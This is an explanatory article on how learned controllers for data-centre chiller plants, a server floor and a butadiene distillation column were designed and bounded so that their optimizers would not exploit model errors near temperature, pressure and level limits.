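# How deployed learned plant controllers were kept from exploiting model error at process limits

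## How an optimizer can break a plant limit by trusting a wrong model

A learned controller is a control program whose model or decision rule comes from plant data or from training in a simulator. Since the late 2010s, a few companies have let such programs run real equipment, including the cooling plants of data centres and commercial buildings and a distillation column in a chemical works. The task is usually to cut energy use or cost while keeping temperatures, pressures and liquid levels within limits. The cheapest way to run a plant is often right beside a limit, so a program that searches for cheap operation with a faulty model can cross that limit, a failure called constraint exploitation.

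### Running a continuous plant

Controlling a chiller plant or a distillation column mostly means holding measured temperatures, pressures, flows and levels steady. For many of these quantities, an operator or a program chooses a target value, called the *setpoint*, and a feedback loop adjusts the equipment to hold it. The standard loop, PID (proportional–integral–derivative) control, moves a valve or a motor based on the current gap between reading and setpoint, the gap accumulated so far, and how fast the gap is changing. If a chiller's setpoint is 44°F and its water leaves at 45°F, the loop makes the compressor work harder.

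According to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, PID loops work poorly when several outside disturbances happen at once or when setpoints change often, and operators then have to step in. Many plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to update the PID loops' setpoints in real time. This keeps the readings steadier, so the plant can run closer to its limits.

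In a chemical plant, the distributed control system (DCS) is the main system for monitoring, conventional control loops and alarms. A building management system does a similar job in a large building, and NIST, the US standards institute, classes both industrial control and building automation as operational technology. An alarm alerts an operator when a reading crosses a threshold, and the operator decides how to respond. An interlock is a fixed rule that automatically blocks an operation or shuts equipment down when a condition fails. For example, an interlock can prevent a compressor from starting when there is no water flow.

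A learned controller usually takes over decisions previously made by an operator, a set of rules or advanced process control, while the interlocks stay in place. At each step it chooses an *action*, such as a setpoint, a valve position or the number of machines running. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which reports trials at two commercial cooling plants, defines two kinds of limit, or *constraint*. An action constraint bounds the action itself, for example a chiller setpoint of at most 42°F, so the controller can check it with certainty before sending the action. An observation constraint bounds a future measurement, for example a water temperature that must stay at or below 45°F for the next quarter of an hour, so checking it in advance requires a prediction.

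### Why cheap operation sits near a limit

A chiller takes heat out of the water that cools a building and pushes it into warmer surroundings. The colder the water has to be, the more work the compressor does. PNNL's *Large Commercial Buildings* (2012), training material from a US national laboratory, estimates that chiller efficiency improves by about 2% for each 1°F increase in chilled-water temperature. A plant that is allowed to supply water at 45°F but runs at 43°F therefore loses roughly 4% in efficiency.

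The benefit of warmer supply water is limited. Pumps may have to move more of it, and a coil that is too warm stops drying the air. The design manual *Chiller System Design and Control*, from the cooling-equipment maker Trane, warns that in systems with variable flow the extra pumping typically outweighs the chiller's saving. Where the chiller saves more energy than the extra pumping uses, total energy use keeps falling as the water warms to 45°F, and only the limit stops the search there. Luo and colleagues saw this happen when their controller at times made the supply water as warm as a 45°F limit allowed.

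Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad (2014), in *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes*, explain that the cheapest steady operating point often has several constraints *active*, meaning that the plant sits exactly on them. Measurement noise, modelling error or a disturbance can then push the plant past a limit, so operators "back off" to a point slightly inside and accept the lost profit. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, aimed to run a Google server floor close to its upper bounds on temperature and pressure without exceeding them. An optimizer makes part of its savings by shrinking the back-off, which leaves less margin for model error.

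### What counts as constraint exploitation

Model error is the difference between what the controller's model or simulator predicts and what the plant does. Constraint exploitation means choosing an action because a wrong model makes it appear to score well and stay within limits. The term doesn't imply intent, since a spreadsheet that sorts options by predicted cost can do it. It can also happen during training, when training favors a decision rule that scores well because of a fault in the simulator.

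A reading above the limit can have other causes, and they need other remedies.

Ordinary prediction error is a model's error on cases that an optimizer did not select for scoring well on its objective. The predictions are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and a test on held-out data measures the error. In constraint exploitation, the controller chooses an action because of the model's error. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the controller would have rejected the action as unsafe if its model had been perfect. If so, the error caused the choice.

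A random disturbance comes from outside the plant. For example, rain suddenly cools the air around a distillation column, and a liquid level that was already close to its limit crosses it. The prediction may have been as good as possible, and any controller running equally close to the limit would probably have crossed it too. Running further from the limit helps with such disturbances, but a better model of the equipment may not.

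Even with a perfect model, a controller can produce bad results if its objective is badly chosen or its list of limits is incomplete. For example, if nobody specified a humidity limit, the controller might warm the water to exactly 45°F, as its instructions permit, and make the building clammy. Adding the missing limit would fix this. However, Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation broke a constraint, but found it very hard to list every constraint beforehand.

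A log entry of 46°F fits all of these. To tell which one occurred, an engineer needs at least the prediction the controller was using at the time.

### An invented example with a 45°F limit

This example uses an imaginary plant and invented numbers. The plant's supply water must not exceed 45°F. The thermometers inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor on the common supply pipe (a discrepancy that Luo and colleagues found in a real plant), so a chiller setpoint of 47°F gives supply water at 45°F. The controller has no formula for this offset and relies on a learned model to predict the supply temperature.

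It has five candidate setpoints, half a degree apart, and each step up saves 1% of the power. For each candidate the model's prediction is 1°F too low, exactly right or 1°F too high, with equal chances and independently of the others. The model is therefore right on average. A prediction that is too low is an *optimistic* error, since it makes the water look colder, and so safer, than it will be. Suppose the errors on one day fall like this:

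| Chiller setpoint | Power (46.0°F = 100) | Predicted supply temperature | Actual supply temperature | Looks safe | Is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.0°F | 100 | 44.0°F | 44.0°F | yes | yes |
| 46.5°F | 99 | 45.5°F | 44.5°F | no | yes |
| 47.0°F | 98 | 45.0°F | 45.0°F | yes | yes |
| 47.5°F | 97 | 44.5°F | 45.5°F | yes | no |
| 48.0°F | 96 | 46.0°F | 46.0°F | no | no |

The optimizer discards 46.5°F and 48.0°F and takes the cheapest of the rest, 47.5°F. The supply water reaches 45.5°F and breaks the limit. The five errors average zero, but the optimistic one made 47.5°F appear to be within the limit, while the pessimistic one only removed an option that the optimizer would not have picked anyway.

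The optimizer breaks the limit more often than not, so that day was not especially unlucky. The cheapest candidate, 48.0°F, looks safe only if its error is optimistic, which has a probability of 1/3, and the optimizer then picks it. Otherwise the optimizer tries 47.5°F, which also looks safe only with an optimistic error, and this adds 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The total probability of breaking the limit is therefore 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, or about 56%. With errors this large, the optimizer does worse than a random choice among the five candidates, which would break the limit 40% of the time. Extending the calculation to the other three candidates shows that the chosen setpoint has an optimistic error 77% of the time, compared with 33% for a setpoint chosen at random.

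Searching more candidates makes a violation more likely, even if the model is no less accurate, because the optimizer has more chances to choose an unsafe candidate that the model wrongly predicts is safe. The controller can combine each setpoint with different pump flows and numbers of cooling towers. For simplicity, we assume that these variants barely change the temperature or the power but that the model errs on each one independently. The optimizer keeps the limit only if the model predicts that every unsafe candidate is unsafe, so with *m* unsafe candidates the chance of a violation is 1 − (2/3)^*m*. Five candidates include two unsafe ones, which gives the 56% above. With ten candidates, four of them unsafe, the chance is 80%, and with twenty, eight of them unsafe, it is 96%.

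Real errors are correlated. A model that predicts too low at 47.5°F probably also does so at 47.4°F, so the roughly 100,000 candidates that Luo and colleagues' controller scored at each step provide far fewer independent chances for error. This correlation weakens the effect but does not reverse it.

Decision analysts call the underlying statistical effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's (2006) *The Optimizer's Curse*. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest case, in which three options are each truly worth zero and their unbiased estimates have a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the figure is about 2. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the paper's simulated figures confirmed that this overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart. It should therefore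 be largest among nearly equivalent actions, and a plant controller has many of them.

### Measurements in simulated plants

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured the effect in three simulated systems: a methane reactor, a small chemical plant and a water network. In each, they trained a model of one constraint, let an optimizer choose operating points for many different cost functions, and checked every choice in the full simulation. Between 37% and 51% of the choices broke the true limit. They then added a safety margin sized to cover the model's error at about 90% of randomly drawn inputs. The margin covered random inputs at about that rate, but between 35% and 49% of the optimizer's choices still broke the limit.

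The margin's loss of coverage comes mostly from the optimizer's selection of points, rather than from the model being generally poor near the edge of the permitted region. Thind and colleagues tested this on the reactor and the chemical plant by comparing the optimizer's choices with random points equally close to the boundary. In almost every run, the margin covered the optimizer's choices less often than the random points, by 12 to 70 percentage points, and in the worst run it covered only 17% of the optimizer's choices. When a strong penalty pulled the optimizer away from the boundary, coverage returned to 100% in 28 of 30 runs.

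They also proved that a margin can have exactly the promised coverage at random points while the optimizer's violation rate is anywhere from 0 to 100%. In their construction, the learned constraint ignores one of two variables. Cost functions that reward a high value of the ignored variable drive the solver to the corner where the omission does the most harm. Raising the coverage level does not help in that case, because the margin contains no information about where the errors are.

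Good test scores and more data are weak protection for the same reason. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of tiny inductors for millimetre-wave chips, describes an "optimization illusion" in which the search converges on a design that the model rates as nearly perfect, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows that the design is far off target. This happened even though the model did well on held-out data. In a synthetic problem in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026), a model trained on the larger data set led the search to a point far outside the true limit because the data were unevenly distributed. A method that relearned the constraint during the search did better with less data.

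None of these experiments involved continuous control of a physical plant, where new readings allow corrections. Lazic and colleagues recomputed their actions every 30 seconds, partly to compensate for model error. This feedback can shorten a violation, but if the model fails to predict that a reading will cross a limit, the correction may start only after it has crossed. Luo and colleagues state that their controller respects its observation constraints if the model that predicts them is correct.

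### Four deployments

Most of the public evidence on how engineers handled the problem in working plants comes from four cases. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system built with the AI laboratory DeepMind for the cooling plants of Google's data centres. The system first worked in advisory mode, recommending actions that people could apply or ignore, and later moved to closed-loop control, in which people no longer approved each action. The server-floor project of Lazic and colleagues dealt with the air around the machines. The other two cases are BCOOLER, the controller used in the trials with Trane, and the Yokogawa controller at Yokkaichi in Japan. Both use reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn from the recorded or simulated results of actions. The companies rarely mention constraint exploitation.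 They describe their measures as ways to ensure safety or respect constraints, so reading a measure as a defence against exploitation is often an inference.

| Case | Operator and developers | Plant | Dates | What the controller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cooling plant | Google, with DeepMind | Cooling systems of several data centres | Recommendations from 2016; direct control reported in August 2018 | Cooling-plant actions, chosen every five minutes |
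| Google server floor | Google | Server floor of one large data centre | Reported in 2018 | Fan speeds and water valves in the air-handling units |
| Trane sites | DeepMind and Google, with Trane | Chiller plants of a university campus and of a mixed-use commercial building | Three-month tests, one with data from 19 July to 1 November 2021; reported in 2022 | Temperature, flow and pressure setpoints; numbers of some machines running |
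| Yokkaichi column | JSR, later ENEOS Materials, with Yokogawa | Butadiene distillation column | 35 days from 17 January to 21 February 2022, then further operation after a maintenance shutdown | Valves that operators had set by hand |

The operator at Yokkaichi changed after the 35-day trial because JSR's elastomers business became ENEOS Materials on 1 April 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced on 30 March 2023 that ENEOS Materials had agreed to adopt the controller formally.

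## What the deployed controllers learned and where their models could be wrong

A working controller's prediction errors cluster in places that depend on how the developers obtained the model, unlike in the invented 45°F example, where every candidate setpoint had the same chance of a misleading prediction. The *model-error region* is the set of plant conditions and actions for which the predicted response is wrong by enough to make a bad action look acceptable.

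The four deployments used three designs. Google's cooling-plant controller and BCOOLER both searched over the predictions of neural networks fitted to plant logs. The server-floor controller optimized with a fitted linear model. The Yokkaichi controller followed a decision rule learned in a simulator.

### Searching over a learned predictor

Gamble and Gao outline the five-minute cycle of Google's cooling-plant controller. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of thousands of sensors. Neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers fitted to past data, then predict the energy efficiency and temperature that would follow from each proposed action. The program drops actions that break its safety constraints or are rated low-confidence, and picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's local control system checks that action again before carrying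 it out. Gamble and Gao don't explain how the program searches the billions of potential actions or how far ahead the networks predict.

BCOOLER is much better documented, and Luo and colleagues call its core algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. Its networks take in 50 measurements, selected from 176 available ones, and 12 action dimensions. At one site these were five temperature setpoints, a water flow, a pressure difference and five counts of running machines. The networks produce 25 predictions, one for energy use and 24 for measurements that have limits. Each five-minute cycle runs as follows:

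1. The program reads the latest measurements and fills short gaps with recent values.
2. Hand-written rules decide how many chillers should run, because that choice has effects over hours and the networks predict only 15 minutes ahead.
3. The program combines possible values of the remaining actions, with more of them close to the previous action than far from it. It drops combinations that break an action constraint and keeps about 100,000.
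4. Ten networks with the same structure predict the results of each combination.
5. The program discards combinations that the networks predict will break an observation constraint, with an extra margin where the networks disagree.
6. It usually sends the remaining action with the best predicted energy use, again adjusted for disagreement. In 5% of cycles it tries another promising action in order to learn from it.
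7. The building management system runs its own safety checks, may alter the action, and passes it to the equipment.

The training data determine what the predictions in step 4 mean. For each logged moment *t*, the energy target is the average power over the next 15 minutes. The target for an upper limit is the highest reading in that window:

y[t] = max(o[t], …, o[t + 15 min])

where *o* is the measurement with the limit. For a lower limit, the lowest reading takes its place. The network therefore learns what usually followed an action in the log, and that includes whatever the controller of the day did five and ten minutes later. Suppose the old controller always lowered the chiller setpoint soon after the water warmed up. The log would show warm setpoints followed by safe temperatures, and the network could predict a safe quarter of an hour even for a controller that keeps the setpoint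 warm throughout. BCOOLER's developers retrained the networks every day with the newest data, which should shrink this error as more of the log comes from BCOOLER itself.

The larger problem is too little data. A month of operation yields about 10,000 examples. Even with each continuous setting limited to four values, Luo and colleagues count about ten million possible actions before the action constraints remove any. A month of data therefore has roughly one example per thousand possible actions, without accounting for differences in weather and cooling demand.

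The examples are also very unevenly spread. Most of the early data came from Trane's rule-based controller, which always responds to the same conditions in the same way, and many of its settings never changed. Networks trained on this data often predicted from the plant's condition alone, regardless of the actions. Their prediction error was still low, because a setting that never changes can't explain any of the variation in the data.

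A network whose predictions don't depend on the action can't help the controller choose one. If it predicts the same supply temperature for all 100,000 candidate actions, the check against the 45°F limit either passes them all or rejects them all. If they all pass, the controller picks the action that scores best without any information about whether that action would violate the limit.

Searching for savings also pushes an optimizer away from the settings that are common in the log, because the old controller has already captured the savings available there. Trane's rules used a fixed setpoint for the condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. BCOOLER chose a lower setpoint on average, which uses more fan power in the towers but saves more power in the chillers. At Google, an operator told Gamble and Gao that the controller had learned to use winter weather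 to produce colder water than normal. Both changes saved energy, but settings that are colder than normal have fewer past examples, so the controllers found these savings where their predictions had less support.

The conditions under which a model is wrong also change over time. Mineral deposits and dirt slowly reduce a chiller's efficiency, and a cleaning restores it at once. Sensor readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. During the BCOOLER trials, engineers made several changes to the software that turned the controller's actions into equipment commands. After each change, a prediction that had been accurate the week before could be wrong for the same readings and action.

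### Whether Google's controller used reinforcement learning

Gamble and Gao write about AI and deep neural networks but never use the words "reinforcement learning". In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) counts BCOOLER as a field experiment in reinforcement learning but does not count Google's data-centre controller as one. Rawat asks for a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of candidate actions and picks the best. Yet Rawat writes in the same passage that BCOOLER builds on "earlier reinforcement learning" for Google's data centres.

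Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, present BCOOLER as an extension of the data-centre system and describe the algorithm the two share as reinforcement learning. Their account, written four years after the original announcement, looks like the kind of source Rawat asks for, and it is better evidence than the lack of any such description in the announcement.

Whether BCOOLER is predictive control or reinforcement learning is not fully settled, because the two labels overlap. It predicts the next 15 minutes and searches for the best action, which an engineer could reasonably call predictive control with a neural network. The reason to call it reinforcement learning is its daily loop, in which the program tries actions on the plant, re-estimates their value and changes its behavior. Gamble and Gao report that performance improved as data accumulated, but not whether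 the controller deliberately tried uncertain actions. Lazic and colleagues use both labels for their server-floor controller, and they list an earlier DeepMind study of data-centre efficiency among the uses of predictive control.

For constraint exploitation, the name makes little difference, because the program searches over learned predictions either way.

### A linear model with repeated re-optimization

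The server-floor controller has a far simpler model. It predicts air temperatures and pressures around the servers as a weighted sum of recent readings and recent control settings:

x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C d[t−1]

Here *x* is the list of measured temperatures and air-pressure differences, and *u* is the list of fan speeds and valve openings in the air-handling units, which blow air over cold-water coils. The list *d* contains the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming chilled water, which are disturbances that the controller can measure but not change. The matrices *A*, *B* and *C* hold the learned weights. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so five steps of history cover two and a half minutes.

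With dozens of units and many dozens of measurements per server row, fitting a full set of weights would take a great deal of data. Lazic and colleagues reduced the number of weights by letting each reading depend only on nearby equipment. For example, in their model the temperature in a cold aisle, where servers draw in their air, depends on at most the six closest air-handling units. They also used the same weights wherever the layout repeats.

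At each step the controller takes the latest readings and plans a sequence of fan and valve settings over several future steps. The plan minimizes a total cost, to which each unit at each future step contributes

Σₛ qₛ(xₛ − target)² + Σ꜀ r꜀(u꜀ − minimum)²

The first sum penalizes temperatures and pressures that differ from their targets. The second penalizes fan speeds and valve openings above their minimum, as a proxy for power and water use. The weights *q* and *r* set the relative importance of the two. The controller carries out only the first step of the plan, then reads the sensors again and makes a new plan.

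The controller must keep the fans and valves within fixed bounds, but it has no hard limit on temperature or pressure. Engineers choose a target, and the penalty for missing it grows with the size of the miss. Any safety margin is therefore the gap between the target and the real limit. BCOOLER would discard an action that it predicts will lead to a temperature 0.1°F over a limit, whereas this controller penalizes a small miss above the target the same as an equal miss below it.

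Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that the floor's true behavior is not linear, but they found a linear approximation good enough in the range where the controller worked. Outside that range it can fail predictably, because a linear model gives every percentage point of valve opening the same effect, wherever the valve stands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point changes the air temperature by 0.05°C when the valve is more than 30% open and by 0.15°C below that. A model fitted between 40% and 60% predicts that closing the valve from 40% to 20% will warm the air by 1°C. The actual rise is 2°C, with 0.5°C from the first ten points and 1.5°C from the rest. The model therefore underestimates the warming from closing the valve, which is what the optimizer tends to do to save water.

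The plan also assumes that disturbances stay constant. If a large computing job starts just after the controller has slowed the fans, the forecast temperatures are too low until the next readings show the extra heat. Sharing weights between similar locations can also cause errors, because a unit with a sticking valve gets the same weights as a typical one.

A linear model has far fewer isolated errors for an optimizer to exploit than a neural network does. Its errors grow steadily with distance from the range of the data, so engineers can guess where it will go wrong before they run it. In the valve example, the error would also grow gradually as the controller acts, because it can move the valve only a limited amount before it replans.

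### The task at the Yokkaichi column

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Heat at the bottom drives off the substance with the lower boiling point as vapor, and the rest collects as liquid. At Yokkaichi the product is butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and the substances mixed with it boil at nearly the same temperature.

The column gets its heat from steam, which the plant pays for, and from waste heat, which is nearly free but varies in supply. Two valves needed constant adjustment to hold the liquid level steady, keep the butadiene pure, and use as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa's undated account of the project, *"A world's first" is now routine*, says that a fluctuating level can spoil the product. It also says that the plant's conventional and advanced controls had failed to manage these valves as the weather changed. Operators moved the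 valves by hand about every 15 minutes, as an ENEOS manager recalls in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article sponsored by Yokogawa.

The goals conflict because replacing steam with waste heat saves money but makes the column depend on a heat source that rises and falls with the rest of the plant. If the heat drops, less liquid boils away and the level climbs. The plant's staff say the controller works within 5% of the target level, and they would like to narrow this to about 2%.

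Unlike BCOOLER, which mostly sends setpoints to lower-level loops, the Yokkaichi controller sets the valve openings itself. In normal operation, it reads measurements from the DCS, uses a learned rule called a *policy* to map them directly to two valve positions, and sends those positions back. The public descriptions don't mention the controller searching over candidate actions or checking a forecast against a limit before it acts.

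### How FKDPP learns a policy

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST) developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. Lingwei Zhu, Yunduan Cui and others presented it that year in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control*. Zhu, Cui and colleagues then tested a closely related algorithm on a commercial simulator of a whole chemical plant in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020). That algorithm learned a stable policy without being given the plant's equations and performed comparably to a leading model-based method.

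*Dynamic policy programming* comes from Azar, Gómez and Kappen, in *Dynamic Policy Programming with Function Approximation*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program estimates the long-run value of each action, meaning the total reward that it expects to follow, and then moves to the action with the highest estimate. When there are few samples the estimates are noisy, and the policy can swing back and forth. Dynamic policy programming adds a penalty for changing the policy too much in one update. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In its usual form, the update is

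new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(η × estimated value)

where a small η means small changes. Suppose a valve has three possible moves, each with probability 1/3, and a noisy batch of data makes one look better by one unit. With η = 1, its probability rises to 58%, where an ordinary greedy update would go straight to 100%. If the next batch shows the opposite, the probability returns to 1/3.

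This averaging removes errors that change from batch to batch, but not a constant fault in the simulator. If the simulator overrates the same move by one unit in every batch, the move's probability reaches 99% after five updates. The penalty on large changes protects against noisy learning, but it only delays the point at which the controller exploits a persistent simulator error.

The *kernel* part lets the program handle many sensors at once. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two situations are, and the program uses these scores to estimate the value of a situation from earlier ones. The 2020 version used a faster approximation, called Fastfood, to keep the computation manageable. With the common bell-shaped kernel, similarity falls to almost zero far from the training examples, so the estimate there carries hardly any information.

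*Factorial* refers to splitting the actions by valve. If each valve has five possible moves, ten valves have almost ten million joint moves (5¹⁰) but only 50 separate ones. The smaller set makes plant-wide control feasible, but it also makes effects that depend on several valves at once harder to represent. With the two valves at Yokkaichi, the reduction is small, from 25 moves to 10.

Earlier methods often needed far too many learning trials for industrial use. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the algorithm needs about 30 on the simulator. He doesn't define a trial for the column, but an experiment on a smaller system gives an idea of the scale.

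Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used KDPP, the version without the factorial part, on three real water tanks stacked one above another. The program adjusted a valve feeding the top tank to hold the bottom tank at 30% full, which is difficult because a change at the valve takes time to reach the bottom. Each trial had 200 valve decisions, two seconds apart. Thirty trials, or 6,000 decisions, took about four hours. The team repeated the whole training ten times.

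| Controller | Time until level was stable | Average level afterwards (target 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| KDPP, one set of readings per decision | Did not become stable | 26.56% ± 11.95 |
| KDPP, four sets of readings per decision | 82 seconds | 31.36% ± 1.49 |

The better learned policy settled in less than half the time the PID loop took, but it then held the water slightly too high. The comparison probably favors the learned policy slightly, because the team tuned the PID loop with the Ziegler–Nichols method, which tends to produce overshoot. The middle row is more relevant to model error. A single set of readings did not show whether the water was rising or falling, and 30 trials did not produce reliable control. A learned policy can therefore fail because it lacks a measurement it needs, even when it trains on the real equipment without a simulator.

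### The reward and the simulator

Matsubara, whose laboratory co-developed the algorithm, said in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement that the key to reinforcement learning is the design of the reward function, which scores the program after each action. Matsubara credited the Yokkaichi policy's reliability to the process knowledge engineers built into it.

The water-tank experiment shows what such a function looks like. With *L* as the level in percent, the reward was

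R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

A level of exactly 30% earns 3.0 points per decision, and a level of 35% earns 2.5. If engineers added a 0.6-point bonus for saving steam, the program would score higher at 35% whenever running there saved enough steam to earn the bonus. In a method like this, a limit restrains the program only as much as the reward penalizes crossing it. A Yokogawa consultant interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) says that FKDPP receives a penalty as it moves away from the desired outcome and that engineers define boundaries for it. The actual reward for the column is not public, so outsiders can't check how it weighed steam against level or purity.

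Even a perfect reward function scores only what happens in the simulator. For the column, Yokogawa used OmegaLand, a plant simulator from its subsidiary Omega Simulation. According to Yokogawa's announcement of the 35-day trial, the plant model came from design information, while the ENEOS manager describes a simulator built with actual plant data. Both can be true if engineers started from the design and then adjusted the model to fit measurements. Neither account describes how closely the simulated column followed the real one.

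The model-error region for this design is wherever the simulator differs from the real column. Design drawings describe clean heat exchangers and valves that move as commanded, and an old column may have neither. Suppose the level responds to a change in heat within two minutes in the simulator but takes six in the real column. A policy trained in that simulator could learn to rely on waste heat until the level is close to its upper edge and then correct. The correction arrives in time in the simulator and earns a high reward, but in the plant the level keeps rising for another four minutes. The policy learned this mistake during training, and at the plant the controller only applies the rule it learned. Comparing each action with the controller's forecast could not catch the error, because this controller makes no forecast.

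The consultant also says that FKDPP avoids "overdependency on simulator accuracy". A plausible reason is that the policy reacts to real measurements, so it can correct some mistakes as they appear, and a short training run gives the program fewer chances to find and exploit the simulator's quirks. But 30 trials cover fewer kinds of weather and fewer upsets than a longer run would, and Yokogawa has published no test of how control changes when the simulator is deliberately made less accurate. Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service*, which covers a related product for small industrial controllers, warns that performance depends on the equipment and on the quality of the customer's data.

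The long operation at Yokkaichi is better evidence that the mismatch was tolerable, but the accounts differ about which policy was running. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says that the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The undated project account says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. It also says that Yokogawa had revised this version using operating data from the column. The accounts could both be right, since the old policy may have still been usable and the new one better. In that case, most of the year's operation tested a policy that engineers had already corrected with data from the real column, so it is weaker evidence of how well a policy trained only in the simulator would have coped.

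## Fixed bounds on what the controller may do

The simplest protection against a wrong prediction is an action constraint, because the program can check it without predicting anything. Between them, the four deployments used four kinds of fixed bound:

- An *action range* sets the lowest and highest value that the controller may choose, for example a fan speed between 30% and 90%.
- A *step limit* caps how far an action may move from one decision to the next, for example five percentage points every 30 seconds.
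- A *narrowed operating regime* keeps the controller inside a smaller region than the plant could safely use.
- A *withheld decision* is one that the learned controller does not make at all. A fixed rule or a person makes it instead.

### Ranges and step limits

Lazic and colleagues put a range and a step limit on every fan and valve of the server floor. Their controller had to learn how the floor responds before it could optimize anything, so it first spent a few hours moving the fans and valves at random. The next setting *u* of each one was

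u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v))

where *v* is a random number between −Δ and +Δ, with every value equally likely. The inner part of the formula adds the random move and cuts off the result at the top of the range, and the outer part does the same at the bottom. The paper gives no values for the limits, so take a valve with an invented range of 30% to 80%, a Δ of five percentage points and a starting position of 76%:

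| Step | Random move | Position without the range | Position sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | +4 | 83% | 80% |
| 3 | −2 | 78% | 78% |
| 4 | −5 | 73% | 73% |

When the optimizer took over, both limits applied to every step of every plan. Lazic and colleagues wrote them into the formula for the action itself:

u[τ] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[τ−1] + Δ tanh(z)))

The optimizer can choose any number *z*, but tanh(z) always lies between −1 and 1, so no choice of *z* can move the valve by more than Δ in one step or take it out of its range. If the optimal plan were to close the example valve from 73% to 30%, the controller would send 68%, then 63%, and so on, reaching 30% after nine steps, or four and a half minutes.

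The range came from historical data. For a floor with no such data, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a conservative range and widening it gradually. They limited the steps because large changes can wear out the hardware over time, but a step limit also helps when the model is wrong, since new readings arrive before a bad action has gone far. This works only if the plant responds quickly, and temperatures along the server racks respond slowly. If a sensor took three minutes to show a change, the example valve could close by 30 points before the sensor showed any effect.

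A step limit also doesn't restrict total movement. In Takami and colleagues' water-tank experiment, the program could move the valve by at most three percentage points every two seconds. The trained policy still opened the valve fully soon after the start, and began closing it before the water reached the target level. A policy that misjudged the delay could have opened the valve fully in the same small steps and closed it too late.

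A conference reviewer asked Lazic and colleagues whether the step limit was their only safety measure during exploration or they also monitored temperatures at critical points. The published paper describes the range and the step limit, but no temperature at which exploration would stop.

Safe exploration within a range is also weak evidence that optimization within the same range will be safe. If each of six fans independently spends a tenth of the exploration period in the slowest tenth of its range, all six will be that slow at once in about one step in a million. But the optimizer's cost function penalizes every fan for running above its minimum speed, so the optimizer can slow all six together whenever its model predicts the aisle will stay cool enough.

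A limit on the rate of change can also serve as a fault detector. *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022), a Google patent application, describes a local controller that compares each proposed setting with a predefined range. In its example, at most ten cooling towers may run, so the controller rejects a proposal to start an eleventh. The controller can also track how fast recent proposals are changing. If the rate passes a threshold, it treats the predictions as unstable and stops using them, whereas the server-floor formula would only shorten the step. The application describes possible designs, so it doesn't prove that Google's data centres worked this way.

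### The ranges for BCOOLER and the Yokkaichi column

Luo and colleagues publish the ranges for one of their two sites. These are some of them:

| Action | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Temperature setpoint of each chiller | 40 to 52°F |
| Cooling-tower temperature setpoint | 40 to 100°F |
| Condenser-water flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute |
| Chilled-water pressure difference | 12.5 to 20 psi |
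| Chillers running with compressors | 0 to 3 |
| Cooling towers running | 1 to 3 |

The ranges are wide, partly because they have to cover every season. In cold weather the plant can cool its water without running the compressors, so the range for the number of running chillers has to include zero.

Every change to a continuous setting must also be a whole multiple of that setting's step size, because the equipment can't act on finer differences. A separate maximum limits how large each change can be. With a hypothetical step size of 0.5°F and a maximum change of 2°F, a chiller set to 44°F could move next to any half degree from 42°F to 46°F. Crossing the whole range from 40°F to 52°F would take six five-minute cycles, or half an hour.

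BCOOLER had to respect 59 action constraints. If the two ends of each of its 12 ranges count separately, they account for 24, leaving 35 that Luo and colleagues don't list. The unlisted constraints and the limits on step length probably rule out most of the roughly ten million possible actions, since the search presumably starts with values already within their ranges.

Constraints like these were one reason for choosing a search, which can drop forbidden combinations. A network that outputs an action directly would need careful tuning to satisfy all the constraints at once.

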